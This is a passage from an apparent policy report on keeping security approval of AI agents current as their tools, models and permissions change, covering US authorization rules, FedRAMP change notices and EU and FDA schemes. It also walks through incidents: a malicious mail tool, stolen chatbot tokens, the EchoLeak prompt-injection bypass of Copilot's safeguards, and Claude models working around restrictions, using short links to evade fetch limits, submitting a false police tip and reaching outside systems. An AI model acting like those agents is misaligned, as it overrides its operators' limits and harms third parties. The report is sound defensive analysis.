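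The evidence can be one-sided. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence in an argument. Lee and colleagues want language models to help draft arguments, but report that the models struggle with accuracy and traceable evidence unless people review the results. They also say that their method does not examine how test results were produced, and that many AI evaluations are hard to reproduce because they lack standard methods. An argument should therefore record who or what ran each test. If the office agent summarised its own attack results, for example, it could leave out the attacks that worked.

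Indicators can miss new attacks. Gohar and colleagues note that continuous frameworks depend on triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes in context. The problem is worse in security than in aviation, because a million messages without a leak may only mean that nobody has attacked yet, whereas a million taxi operations without an overrun are good evidence about ordinary runway hazards. Indicators that measure a safeguard directly, such as the share of messages that were approved, avoid part of this problem because they work without detecting attacks. They still cover only the leak routes the team knows about, so an agent that leaks information through its choice of which approved web pages to open would pass every check in the table.

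There is little evidence that these arguments make systems safer. Many industries that use them also have strict testing, inspections and legal liability, so a good safety record doesn't show what the arguments contributed. Dynamic versions have little track record, and *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications "remain scarce". Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. Lee and colleagues tried one of their patterns on an AI system that scores bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, an AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. This comparison of reviewers doesn't show whether writing the argument prevented any mistakes.

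Operators could collect better evidence with little effort. After each incident, they could check whether one of the recorded conditions had failed beforehand, and whether anyone had acted on it. If most incidents involved conditions that nobody had recorded, operators would be placing too much confidence in the arguments. If most followed a failed check that somebody ignored, operators would need to change how they respond to failed checks, and a more detailed argument wouldn't help.

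## Renewing official approval while the system changes

By day 30, three of the four claims in the office agent's assurance argument are false. Someone with the authority to accept the risk must still decide whether the company may keep using the agent. US government agencies call this decision an authorization to operate, and they have spent more than a decade trying to keep it current for systems that change between reviews.

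### What the official approves

US agencies follow the process in NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018). The agency first rates the system by how much harm a breach could do. It then selects controls (safeguards such as access limits and logging) from NIST's catalogue and puts them in place. Assessors check whether the controls work. An authorizing official receives the assessors' report, the system's security plan and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.

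*Outpaced*, a policy brief on military software (Carroll, 2026), explains that an approval applies to particular people using particular technology for one mission, so an agency that wants to use the same software for another mission needs another authorization. An agent can move to a new mission without any technical change. If staff start asking an approved scheduling assistant to compare suppliers' bids, its tools and permissions may be unchanged, but the official who approved it never accepted the risk of using it for that purpose.

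### From a three-year renewal to ongoing authorization

Agencies used to reauthorise each system every three years, or sooner after a significant change. According to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*, the requirement was 14 years old when NIST published a short guide to replacing it in 2014. The office agent changed on four of its first 41 days. At that pace, it would change more than a hundred times before its first three-year renewal.

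Ongoing authorization replaces the expiry date with a schedule of reviews. At each review, the official looks at current information about the system and decides whether the risk is still acceptable, according to a passage of NIST's guide quoted in *Ongoing Authorization* by the software company Rise8. Events can also prompt a decision. Full reauthorization mostly follows an event that pushes the risk above the level the official had accepted, according to another passage quoted in FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*. NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system" and leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for recognising one.

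This depends on good monitoring. *Special Publication 800-137*, NIST's monitoring guide by Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues, calls for monitoring that shows what assets the organisation has, which threats and vulnerabilities it faces, and whether its safeguards work. For the office agent, that would mean an up-to-date list of tools and suppliers, news of published attacks, and a regular test of whether the host still holds back unapproved messages. If the host didn't report its permission settings, the official would see the same information on day 31 as on day 29, even though a user had removed the main safeguard in between.

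### Continuous authorization in the US military

The US Defense Department went further with its memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), which lets an approved system run with no expiry date. The official responsible for the system has to show that its controls are monitored in close to real time and that the organization can respond to attacks as they happen. Scanning for flaws and patching them doesn't count as such a response. The software also has to come from an approved development platform that controls what goes into it.

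The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* list the evidence required for continuous authorization. An applicant must already have an ordinary authorization with no "high" or "very high" findings. It must submit a diagram of the system's boundary, including data flows and external connections, demonstrate its monitoring dashboard, and provide an automatically exported list of software components. An outside team must carry out a penetration test (a simulated attack) within 90 days and every year thereafter. If monitoring shows a problem outside agreed thresholds, the department can review the authorization and revoke it.

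In effect, the department approves the pipeline that makes the changes, so officials don't have to approve each change. This is sensible when every change goes through the pipeline, because automatic checks there can stop a bad one. For the office agent, the web tool on day 12 and the new model and memory file on day 41 could go through such a pipeline. Changes made by the mail tool's supplier and by the employee who clicked "always allow" would bypass it. The yearly penetration test would also miss most of the configurations an agent passes through.

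A system that loses its continuous authorization can return to its ordinary one. For an agent, the documents supporting that ordinary authorization could describe a configuration that no longer exists. The criteria require teams to update these documents as monitoring reveals changes, so how serious the problem is depends on whether a team does so.

In 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to its whole risk framework. The department presents it as a move away from "snapshot in time" assessments. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, lists automation, critical controls and continuous monitoring among the principles, which don't specify what evidence an applicant should submit. In mid-2026 the department still had the 2022 memo and the evaluation criteria in its online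 library, so teams probably still work from them.

Carroll considers the authorization process a major obstacle even after these reforms. The brief recommends that once a system meets its critical controls, continuous attacks by AI agents should replace much of the remaining checklist for as long as the system is in service. This would suit a system whose weak points change with every new tool. Carroll also warns that people may trust the automated results too much, and that a collection of every system's vulnerabilities would need protecting.

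### FedRAMP's procedure for a change

Agencies that rent cloud services have less control over changes, because the provider makes them. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the results. Providers used to need permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that all providers could notify their customers instead. The consolidated rules issued in June make this the standard procedure, and FedRAMP intends them to remain valid until the end of 2028.

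Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider works through five questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? If it isn't, the procedure ends there.
2. Does it move the service to another certification class? If so, the service needs a new assessment.
3. Is it a routine change that recurs as part of normal operations or maintenance? If so, the provider needn't notify anyone.
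4. Is it transformative, meaning that it brings substantial new risks that someone must assess in depth? If so, the provider notifies FedRAMP and its customers at least 30 business days before starting, and again with final plans at least 10 business days before. It sends two more notices, one within 5 business days of finishing the change and one within 5 business days of finishing its verification.
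5. If none of these applies, the change is adaptive, and the provider sends a notice within 10 business days after finishing it.

FedRAMP treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change, provided it doesn't expose federal customer data to a new service. Adding an AI capability that affects such data in a new way is transformative, for instance if the provider starts training on it. Routine changes include ordinary patches, new firewall rules and refreshed access tokens.

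Each notice must explain why the provider chose that type, include an impact analysis and name whoever approved the change. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change before completing the notices and assessment.

The order in which providers answer FedRAMP's questions about a change could matter a good deal for agents. In its April 2025 draft, FedRAMP told providers to choose the most serious type of change that probably applied. Under the 2026 rules, they ask whether a change is routine before they ask whether it is transformative, so a weekly change can be classed as routine before anyone considers how much risk it brings. FedRAMP's tests for routine changes should exclude most new capabilities. But a provider that gives its agent a new tool every week could argue that adding tools is normal operation, and providers would then file the fewest notices for the agents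 that change fastest.

For 20x, the newer type of FedRAMP certification, the rules have applied to new certifications since 4 July 2026. Existing 20x certifications have to comply from 1 January 2027, with a grace period that ends at their first independent assessment started after that date. For Rev5, the older type, the rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027 and the grace period ends on 1 June. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

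The June rules also replace the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP certification". Providers and agencies could easily confuse the old term with an authorization to operate, which is still each agency's decision. Certification classes B, C and D correspond to the former low, moderate and high levels, and the new class A is for providers working toward a higher class.

### The office agent's changes under these rules

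Suppose a cloud provider sold the office agent to federal agencies as a certified service. FedRAMP's examples don't exactly match the agent's changes, so the table's classifications are interpretations of the rules, not official rulings.

| Change | Probable type | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12, web tool | Transformative, because customer data can now leave in a web address | Twice before the change and twice after |
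| Day 20, new description of the mail tool | Routine if the provider adopts it as an ordinary update, and no type at all if nobody notices it | None |
| Day 30, "always allow" | Outside the rules, because the customer changed its own setting | None |
| Day 41, new model | Adaptive if customer data stays within approved services, and otherwise probably transformative | Once after the change, or as for day 12 |
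| Day 41, memory file | Transformative, because the agent now keeps customer data between sessions | Twice before the change and twice after |

The classification for day 12 is the most debatable. Thirty business days is six weeks, so the first notice would have been due 30 days before the agent went into service. A provider who thought of the web tool as read-only would probably call the change adaptive, and agencies might then not hear of it until day 26. To classify the change correctly, the provider has to realise that a web address can carry data out. An in-depth assessment would probably reveal this, but under these rules the provider has to classify the change before deciding whether one is necessary.

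How the provider handles the change on day 20 depends largely on whether somebody reads the new text. As an ordinary update, the change requires no notice. If the provider discovers that the new sentence has caused the agent to send subject lines to an outside website, it probably has a security incident to report. Davis Wright Tremaine says the first incident report is due within 15 minutes to one business day, depending on the severity and the certification class.

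The agency is responsible for the click on day 30, because FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* requires agencies to keep the settings they control in line with their own authorization. An agency that lets each employee make this choice would therefore need its own way to find out what each one chose.

### Changes that nobody submits

FedRAMP's procedure starts when a provider evaluates a change it plans to make, but some changes to an agent are never evaluated this way. During a single session, a supplier can alter a tool, the host can load the updated tool list, and the agent can write to its memory or start a sub-agent. A session may end within minutes, while the shortest deadline for a change notice is 5 business days. Providers also send agencies a quarterly report, but an agent could gain and lose a tool between two reports.

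Sending officials a notice for each of these changes wouldn't help. If the office agent did 20 tasks a day and saved one note to its memory after each, it would change its own configuration 1,300 times in a quarter of 65 working days. No official could read that many notices about one agent, and almost all of them would concern details such as a preferred meeting time.

Replacing an access token before it expires is routine maintenance in an ordinary cloud service, but for an agent, each refresh can prolong a permission that should have ended with the task it was for. Permission creep could therefore continue for years through changes that FedRAMP classes as routine.

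An official could instead approve a set of limits on the agent, along with the code that enforces them. The limits might specify which servers the agent can connect to, which abilities it can combine, and how long its permissions last. Runtime authorization would check each action against those limits, and only a change to the limits or the enforcement code would require the notice procedure. The official would have far fewer changes to consider, but would depend heavily on the enforcement code being correct.

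### Notice or permission

In its April 2025 draft, FedRAMP argued for notice instead of approval. It said the old process slowed improvements, raised costs, encouraged providers to run separate versions of their services for the government, and made services less secure by holding back security improvements. A single agency could block a change that every other customer wanted. FedRAMP believes that an agency that authorises a cloud service has already accepted that the provider will keep improving it. It says the agency's officials should watch the overall risk and leave engineering decisions to the provider and its assessors.

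Some testimony suggests that waiting for approval does harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who describes fixes for known operational problems "sitting on the shelf" until they could go through authorization. But Carroll searched public and internal government sources for figures on how long authorizations take, and found no benchmarks for the whole process or any stage of it. It is therefore hard to say how much time giving notice saves, or whether the old reviews caught enough problems to justify the delay.

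The main argument against notice is that the provider decides how serious its own change is, and has a commercial reason to choose the type that lets it release sooner. FedRAMP can ask for the records of that decision, but by then the change may already be in use.

FedRAMP has also dropped some protections. In the 2025 draft, a provider couldn't make a transformative change without an independent assessor's agreement. The 2026 rules only recommend a review, and only for questions that need human judgement. The December 2025 version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* required providers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes whenever feasible. The June 2026 change rules don't include that requirement.

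Notifying agencies of a change also does little if they don't read the notice. FedRAMP reports that government auditors commonly fault agencies for failing to monitor their cloud services properly. Requiring permission would at least stop the change until somebody responded, although an official with hundreds of requests to approve might review them no more carefully than the users who accept 97% of permission prompts.

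FedRAMP's argument is strongest for repairs, because delaying a patch leaves a known vulnerability unfixed. It is weaker for new abilities. Making an agency wait six weeks for a web tool would inconvenience its staff somewhat, but it would also give assessors time to notice that the tool can leak email. A new model falls somewhere in between, because only testing can show whether it resists attacks better or worse than the old one.

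The provider could release each new tool switched off and let each agency turn it on after its own review. This would restore the agency's choice without letting one agency delay the others, and it is close to the opt-out that FedRAMP dropped. It would be harder with models, because the provider would have to keep old ones running for agencies that declined the new one, and its own supplier might retire them anyway.

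### Guidance written for agents

So far, agencies have little official guidance on applying any of this to agents. NIST plans overlays that would adapt its general controls to agents, but these were still proposals in October 2026. Until NIST publishes them, an authorizing official has to work out which general controls cover a tool definition or a memory file.

The September order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" has also made federal guidance harder to find. NIST did not change its earlier publications, and some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Anyone looking for guidance on agents now has to search for both terms.

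The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in four other countries deals with changing agents more directly. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

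To prevent this, the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and tool versions that the operator checks regularly, and automatic restrictions on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. They would expand an agent's access in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would probably rule out, from the start, an assistant that reads the staff's mail.

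After an incident, the operator has to decide when the agent can run again. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends verifying and strengthening the agent's containment first. This guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the guidance also recommends that executives take part in the decision to restart, after hearing the risks.

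### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of other products have a third option besides notice and permission: they can approve some future changes when they approve the product. The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses this option for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in its technical documentation, and those changes then don't count as substantial modifications.

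These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The office agent would not normally count as high-risk, but it could if the company began using it to rank job applicants. The company could then take on the provider's duties under the Act. As with Carroll's missions, this could happen without any change to the agent's tools or permissions.

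The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain the software on images from new hospitals.

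In its 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts. The first describes a limited number of specific changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.

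An authorizing official could ask for a similar plan for an agent. The example below is for the office agent, and no regulator has approved anything like it.

| Change allowed in advance | Condition | Needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| A new model from the same supplier | It resists current attacks, through every source of text, at least as well as the old model | A model from another supplier |
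| A new tool that can neither send data out nor change anything | The security team reads its definition, labels it and pins it | Any tool that can send data out, including in a web address |
| An edited tool definition | The security team compares the old and new texts | An edit that gives the tool a new use or destination |
| Sending to colleagues without confirmation | The permission ends with the task | Outside addresses, or permission with no end date |

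Under this plan, the web tool would have needed a new decision on day 12. The host would have withheld the altered mail definition on day 20 until someone read it, and would have refused the unlimited permission on day 30. On day 41, a new model from the same supplier could have gone into service after passing its tests, but the memory file would have needed its own decision because the plan doesn't cover it. Officials would have had two decisions to make in six weeks, or three if someone had still wanted the permission refused on day 30.

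The plan works only if the host can detect and block these changes. The host might not notice a change to a tool that runs on its supplier's machines, and all the official schemes have the same weakness. Because changes can combine, the operator would also have to check each one against the agent as it currently runs.

The condition for new models is the hardest to adapt from medicine. A fixed test suits software that looks for tumours, but attackers can study a test and adapt to it, so a pass mark that the official approved on day 0 could mean little by day 41. The plan therefore compares the old and new models on current attacks and sets no fixed score. The official would also have to approve who chooses those attacks and how often they update them, because an operator in a hurry to release a new model could otherwise choose easy ones.

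## What has happened in deployed agents

A change plan like the one for the office agent works only if the host detects the changes. Detection could have helped in only some of the incidents since 2025. In one, an update made a working tool act against its users. In others, the agent hadn't changed, and the cause was a stolen credential, a flaw present from the start, or a model doing something its instructions did not forbid.

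### A mail tool with a hidden recipient

The package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through the delivery service Postmark. Developers installed it from npm, a public directory of JavaScript software, and for 15 versions it worked as described. According to the security company Koi, version 1.0.16 then added a single line of code that used the BCC field to send the package's author a hidden copy of every message from the agent. Koi describes this as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

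ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious on 26 September in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Koi says its scanner flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. Koi sells the scanner, so its praise for the product deserves some caution, but Postmark confirms that the package secretly copied emails. The package's author didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted it from npm, which prevented new installations but left existing ones running.

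Nobody knows how many messages leaked. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and counted each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But one developer's automated builds can download the same package many times, so the number of organisations may be lower. ThaiCERT also puts all downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. At 1,500 a week, version 1.0.16 would have reached that total in eight days, leaving almost no downloads for the 15 versions before it. The weekly figure was probably a peak, and the number of victims may be well below 300.

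Several of the defences described earlier would have missed the change. Koi says nothing else changed in the new version, so the tool's definition would still have matched its pin. ProbeID would have found nothing if the tool still reported success. A confirmation box wouldn't have helped, because the host shows the user the message the model proposed, and the tool added the BCC afterwards. A limit on which servers the tool could contact would probably have failed too, since Postmark's own servers would have delivered the copy.

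Pinning the package would have protected an operator who had already approved version 1.0.15, because version 1.0.16 would never have run. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have had one new line to read. But an operator who first installed the tool after 17 September would have pinned the malicious version.

For the office agent, the automatic check on claim 1 compares packages with a stored list, so it would have failed on the day of the update. The indicator for claim 2, the share of outgoing messages with a matching approval, could also have caught the first copied message, but only if the team took the recipients from the mail service's delivery records. The host's log would show only the recipient the user had approved.

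Postmark says it had never published its MCP server on npm and had nothing to do with this package. According to Koi, the package's author copied the code from Postmark's real repository. An assessor who checked Postmark's documentation for its official tools could have rejected the package at version 1.0.0, before the update. That check would have been easy to skip because the author used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects.

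Skills from public marketplaces are open to the same kind of attack. A skill can include code as well as instructions, so a reviewer has to compare both after each update.

### Stolen tokens from a website chatbot

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected it through OAuth to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the resulting tokens.

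According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

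One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in with the stolen credential late on 12 August, listed the kinds of record in the account, counted them, and looked up the limits on requests. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide it. The text contained 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare learned of the breach from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, three days after they had revoked the stolen credential.

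Comparing configurations would have shown no change in this case, because the chatbot, its permissions and its data connections were the same as before. The only difference was who held the token. Prompt injection played no part.

Checking where requests came from would have had a better chance of stopping the intruder. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of network addresses, and the intruder used others. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted the token only from the known addresses, the intruder would have had to work from inside Drift's systems. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, along with monitoring for large exports. But a three-minute export is over before anyone can act on an alert, so the system would have to block it automatically.

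Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its third-party connections every week. About four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the main theft, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance (4.5/7) of falling within that period. Even then, an intruder still inside Drift's systems might have been able to take the new secret. Shortening the life of access tokens would probably have helped less, because the intruder also had refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens.

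Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. A chatbot that lets website visitors contact a company has little need to export every support case. Sophos (2025), another security company, says it significantly reduced the risk to customer data by using Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Its Secureworks unit had shut down Drift and all its connections in April. The Record reports that Okta, which sells login systems, said it was unaffected, although it saw failed attempts to use a stolen token against its Salesforce account.

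Customers also had to work out which tokens to cancel. Google's team first advised them on 26 August, passing on Salesloft's view that companies without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later Google told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised, because the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

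Drift has kept changing since then. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three new subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data) for services that include Drift. One of them supplies a chatbot. A customer who assessed Drift in January would have had three reasons to reassess it by June. Operators can't expect the suppliers of most tools to announce such changes.

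### A flaw in Copilot's default settings

The EchoLeak attack let an outsider send one email and take company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and files. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses. It got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect prompt injections and a safeguard that removes links.

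Aim Labs found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published the findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack and customers didn't need to do anything, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Microsoft is better placed than its customers to know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and customers have little way of checking.

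No change after approval caused this. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* makes clear that the standard settings were vulnerable.

The three-label rule could have flagged the danger if the assessor had labelled Copilot correctly. Copilot clearly read outside mail and private data. It was harder to tell whether it could also send data out, because Microsoft had added a safeguard to prevent that. An assessor who relied on the safeguard would have left out the third label and passed the system. It would have been better to assume that an assistant that can produce links can leak data through them until an adversarial test shows otherwise.

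Microsoft and Aim Labs knew about the flaw for about four months before customers generally did. Keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready is normal practice, and it probably protected customers here. But because of this delay, an operator who waits for an entry in an attack catalogue before reassessing an agent will act too late for some attacks.

The fix changed an approved system and made customers safer without any action on their part. A supplier can weaken a safeguard just as quietly. Attack results from before May 2025 also apply to a version of Copilot that no longer exists.

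### Unintended actions in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions, and in some cases exploiting basic software flaws. No outsider caused the incidents. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

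On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website while making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited several actions, including making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

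Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model, the task and the instructions had presumably not changed since Anthropic approved them. The instructions had a gap, and a longer list of prohibitions would probably have had others. A host that let the model read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip regardless of the model's behavior. The logs contained the evidence from the start, so a daily search for submitted forms would have found the tip within a day.

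Limits enforced by code can have gaps too. In one category of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Under the repair suggested for the office agent on day 12, the host would open only addresses that the user typed. The host would also have to check where each address leads, because a short link can redirect to a different site.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the suspension. The suspension resembles Shajari's rule that an agent should lose authority when the evidence supporting that authority fails, although here people made the decision. It may make some tests less realistic, because tests on stored or simulated pages can't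 show how a model would treat live ones.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anyone who approved those tests was wrongly assuming that the models were offline, and one attempt to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the error.

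The same kind of assumption weakened the search for incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed other transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, after it noticed the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

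Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a very small test of the search. By the same calculation as for failed attacks, finding all four is compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), even if the four were a random sample.

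### Which cases involved a change

| Case | Did something change after approval? | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, the tool's code, though the false identity was there from the start | A security company | 9 days from the hostile version to the public malware record |
| Drift tokens | Yes, who held the tokens, but not the chatbot | For Cloudflare, its suppliers | 12 days from the first known thefts to revocation, and 151 from the start of the intrusion |
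| EchoLeak | No | Outside researchers | Unknown before the report, then about four months to a fix |
| False police tip | No | Anthropic | 72 days, and 9 more before the police knew |
| Tests connected to the internet | No known change, only a faulty set-up | Anthropic | About seven months for the January incident |

Comparing the approved and running configurations would have revealed only the postmark-mcp case. Pinning packages is therefore worthwhile but not sufficient. Preventing or detecting the other four cases would have required limits on what a token or a model could do, a test of an assumption, or someone reading the logs.

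Each case shows that its route works in practice, but the five cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Nobody has counted the agents in use, and the figure of 700 organisations potentially affected through Drift is hard to interpret without the total number of Drift customers. Two of the five cases involved a change, but this 40% share can't be generalised to all incidents because the five are drawn only from those that became public.

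The publicly known incidents are also a biased sample, because they depend on who was looking and why. Koi had a scanner to sell, Aim Labs was looking for flaws in a famous product, and researchers found Cursor's approval flaw, CVE-2025-54136, by looking for it. The registry measurements count changes systematically but don't show whether any of them did harm.

Anthropic's cases are public because the company searched its logs and published the results. A developer that never searches has nothing to disclose, so a longer list of incidents may reflect better monitoring rather than worse behaviour. Fortune notes that OpenAI also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September. The two companies' counts are comparable only if they searched equally hard and used the same definition of an incident.

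The two attacks that succeeded were also fairly conspicuous. postmark-mcp copied every message to one fixed address, and the intruder who used the Drift tokens exported large volumes of data from hundreds of companies at about the same time. A tool that copied one invoice a month, or an intruder who took a single company's records, would be less likely to be reported publicly. The lack of subtle cases is therefore weak evidence that subtle attacks are rare.

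### What organisations say about their agents

Surveys can include organisations that have never published an incident, but the answers depend heavily on the questions. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article's expert comments come from an executive at Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that limits connections between systems.

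Seventy percent of organisations surveyed said their AI now does things on its own that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. The headline finding, that these organisations let AI act without human approval, is broader than what they said. A company whose agent has started filing receipts by itself could truthfully say yes while still requiring approval for everything important. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change live systems with nobody checking its work, which is a narrower result and probably a more informative one.

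In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the same people answered all these questions, at least 21% (70 minus 49) and at most 51% of the organisations have given AI more freedom to act and can't audit everything it does. With a random sample of 1,100, each percentage would have a margin of error of about three points, but the choice of respondents and their knowledge of their own systems could easily cause larger errors.

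Three-quarters of respondents reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have or taken an action nobody had approved. These figures may include harmless near misses as well as real breaches, so the missing incident rate can't be calculated from them. They also leave out anything respondents didn't notice.

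Only a quarter of respondents named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Others may have such limits too, since each respondent could name only two controls. However, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Organisations that require approval may get less protection from it than they think, because users readily accept permission prompts.

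None of these figures shows how many organisations keep a current inventory of their agents and tools. A company could audit every action of the agents it knows about and still have no record of an MCP server that a developer installed last week. Koi says such servers never appear in asset inventories. It gives no figures for this, and the claim is surely too broad, but the gap is real where employees can install tools themselves.

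An inventory is most useful when a warning arrives. For postmark-mcp, operators needed to know which agents used the package and in which version. For Drift, they needed a list of every service connected to the chatbot and every supplier that might also be affected. Sophos had to check with three of its suppliers, and one hadn't answered when Sophos published its notice. Cloudflare disconnected every third-party integration from Salesforce, not just Drift, then reconnected them one by one with new secrets and stricter controls.
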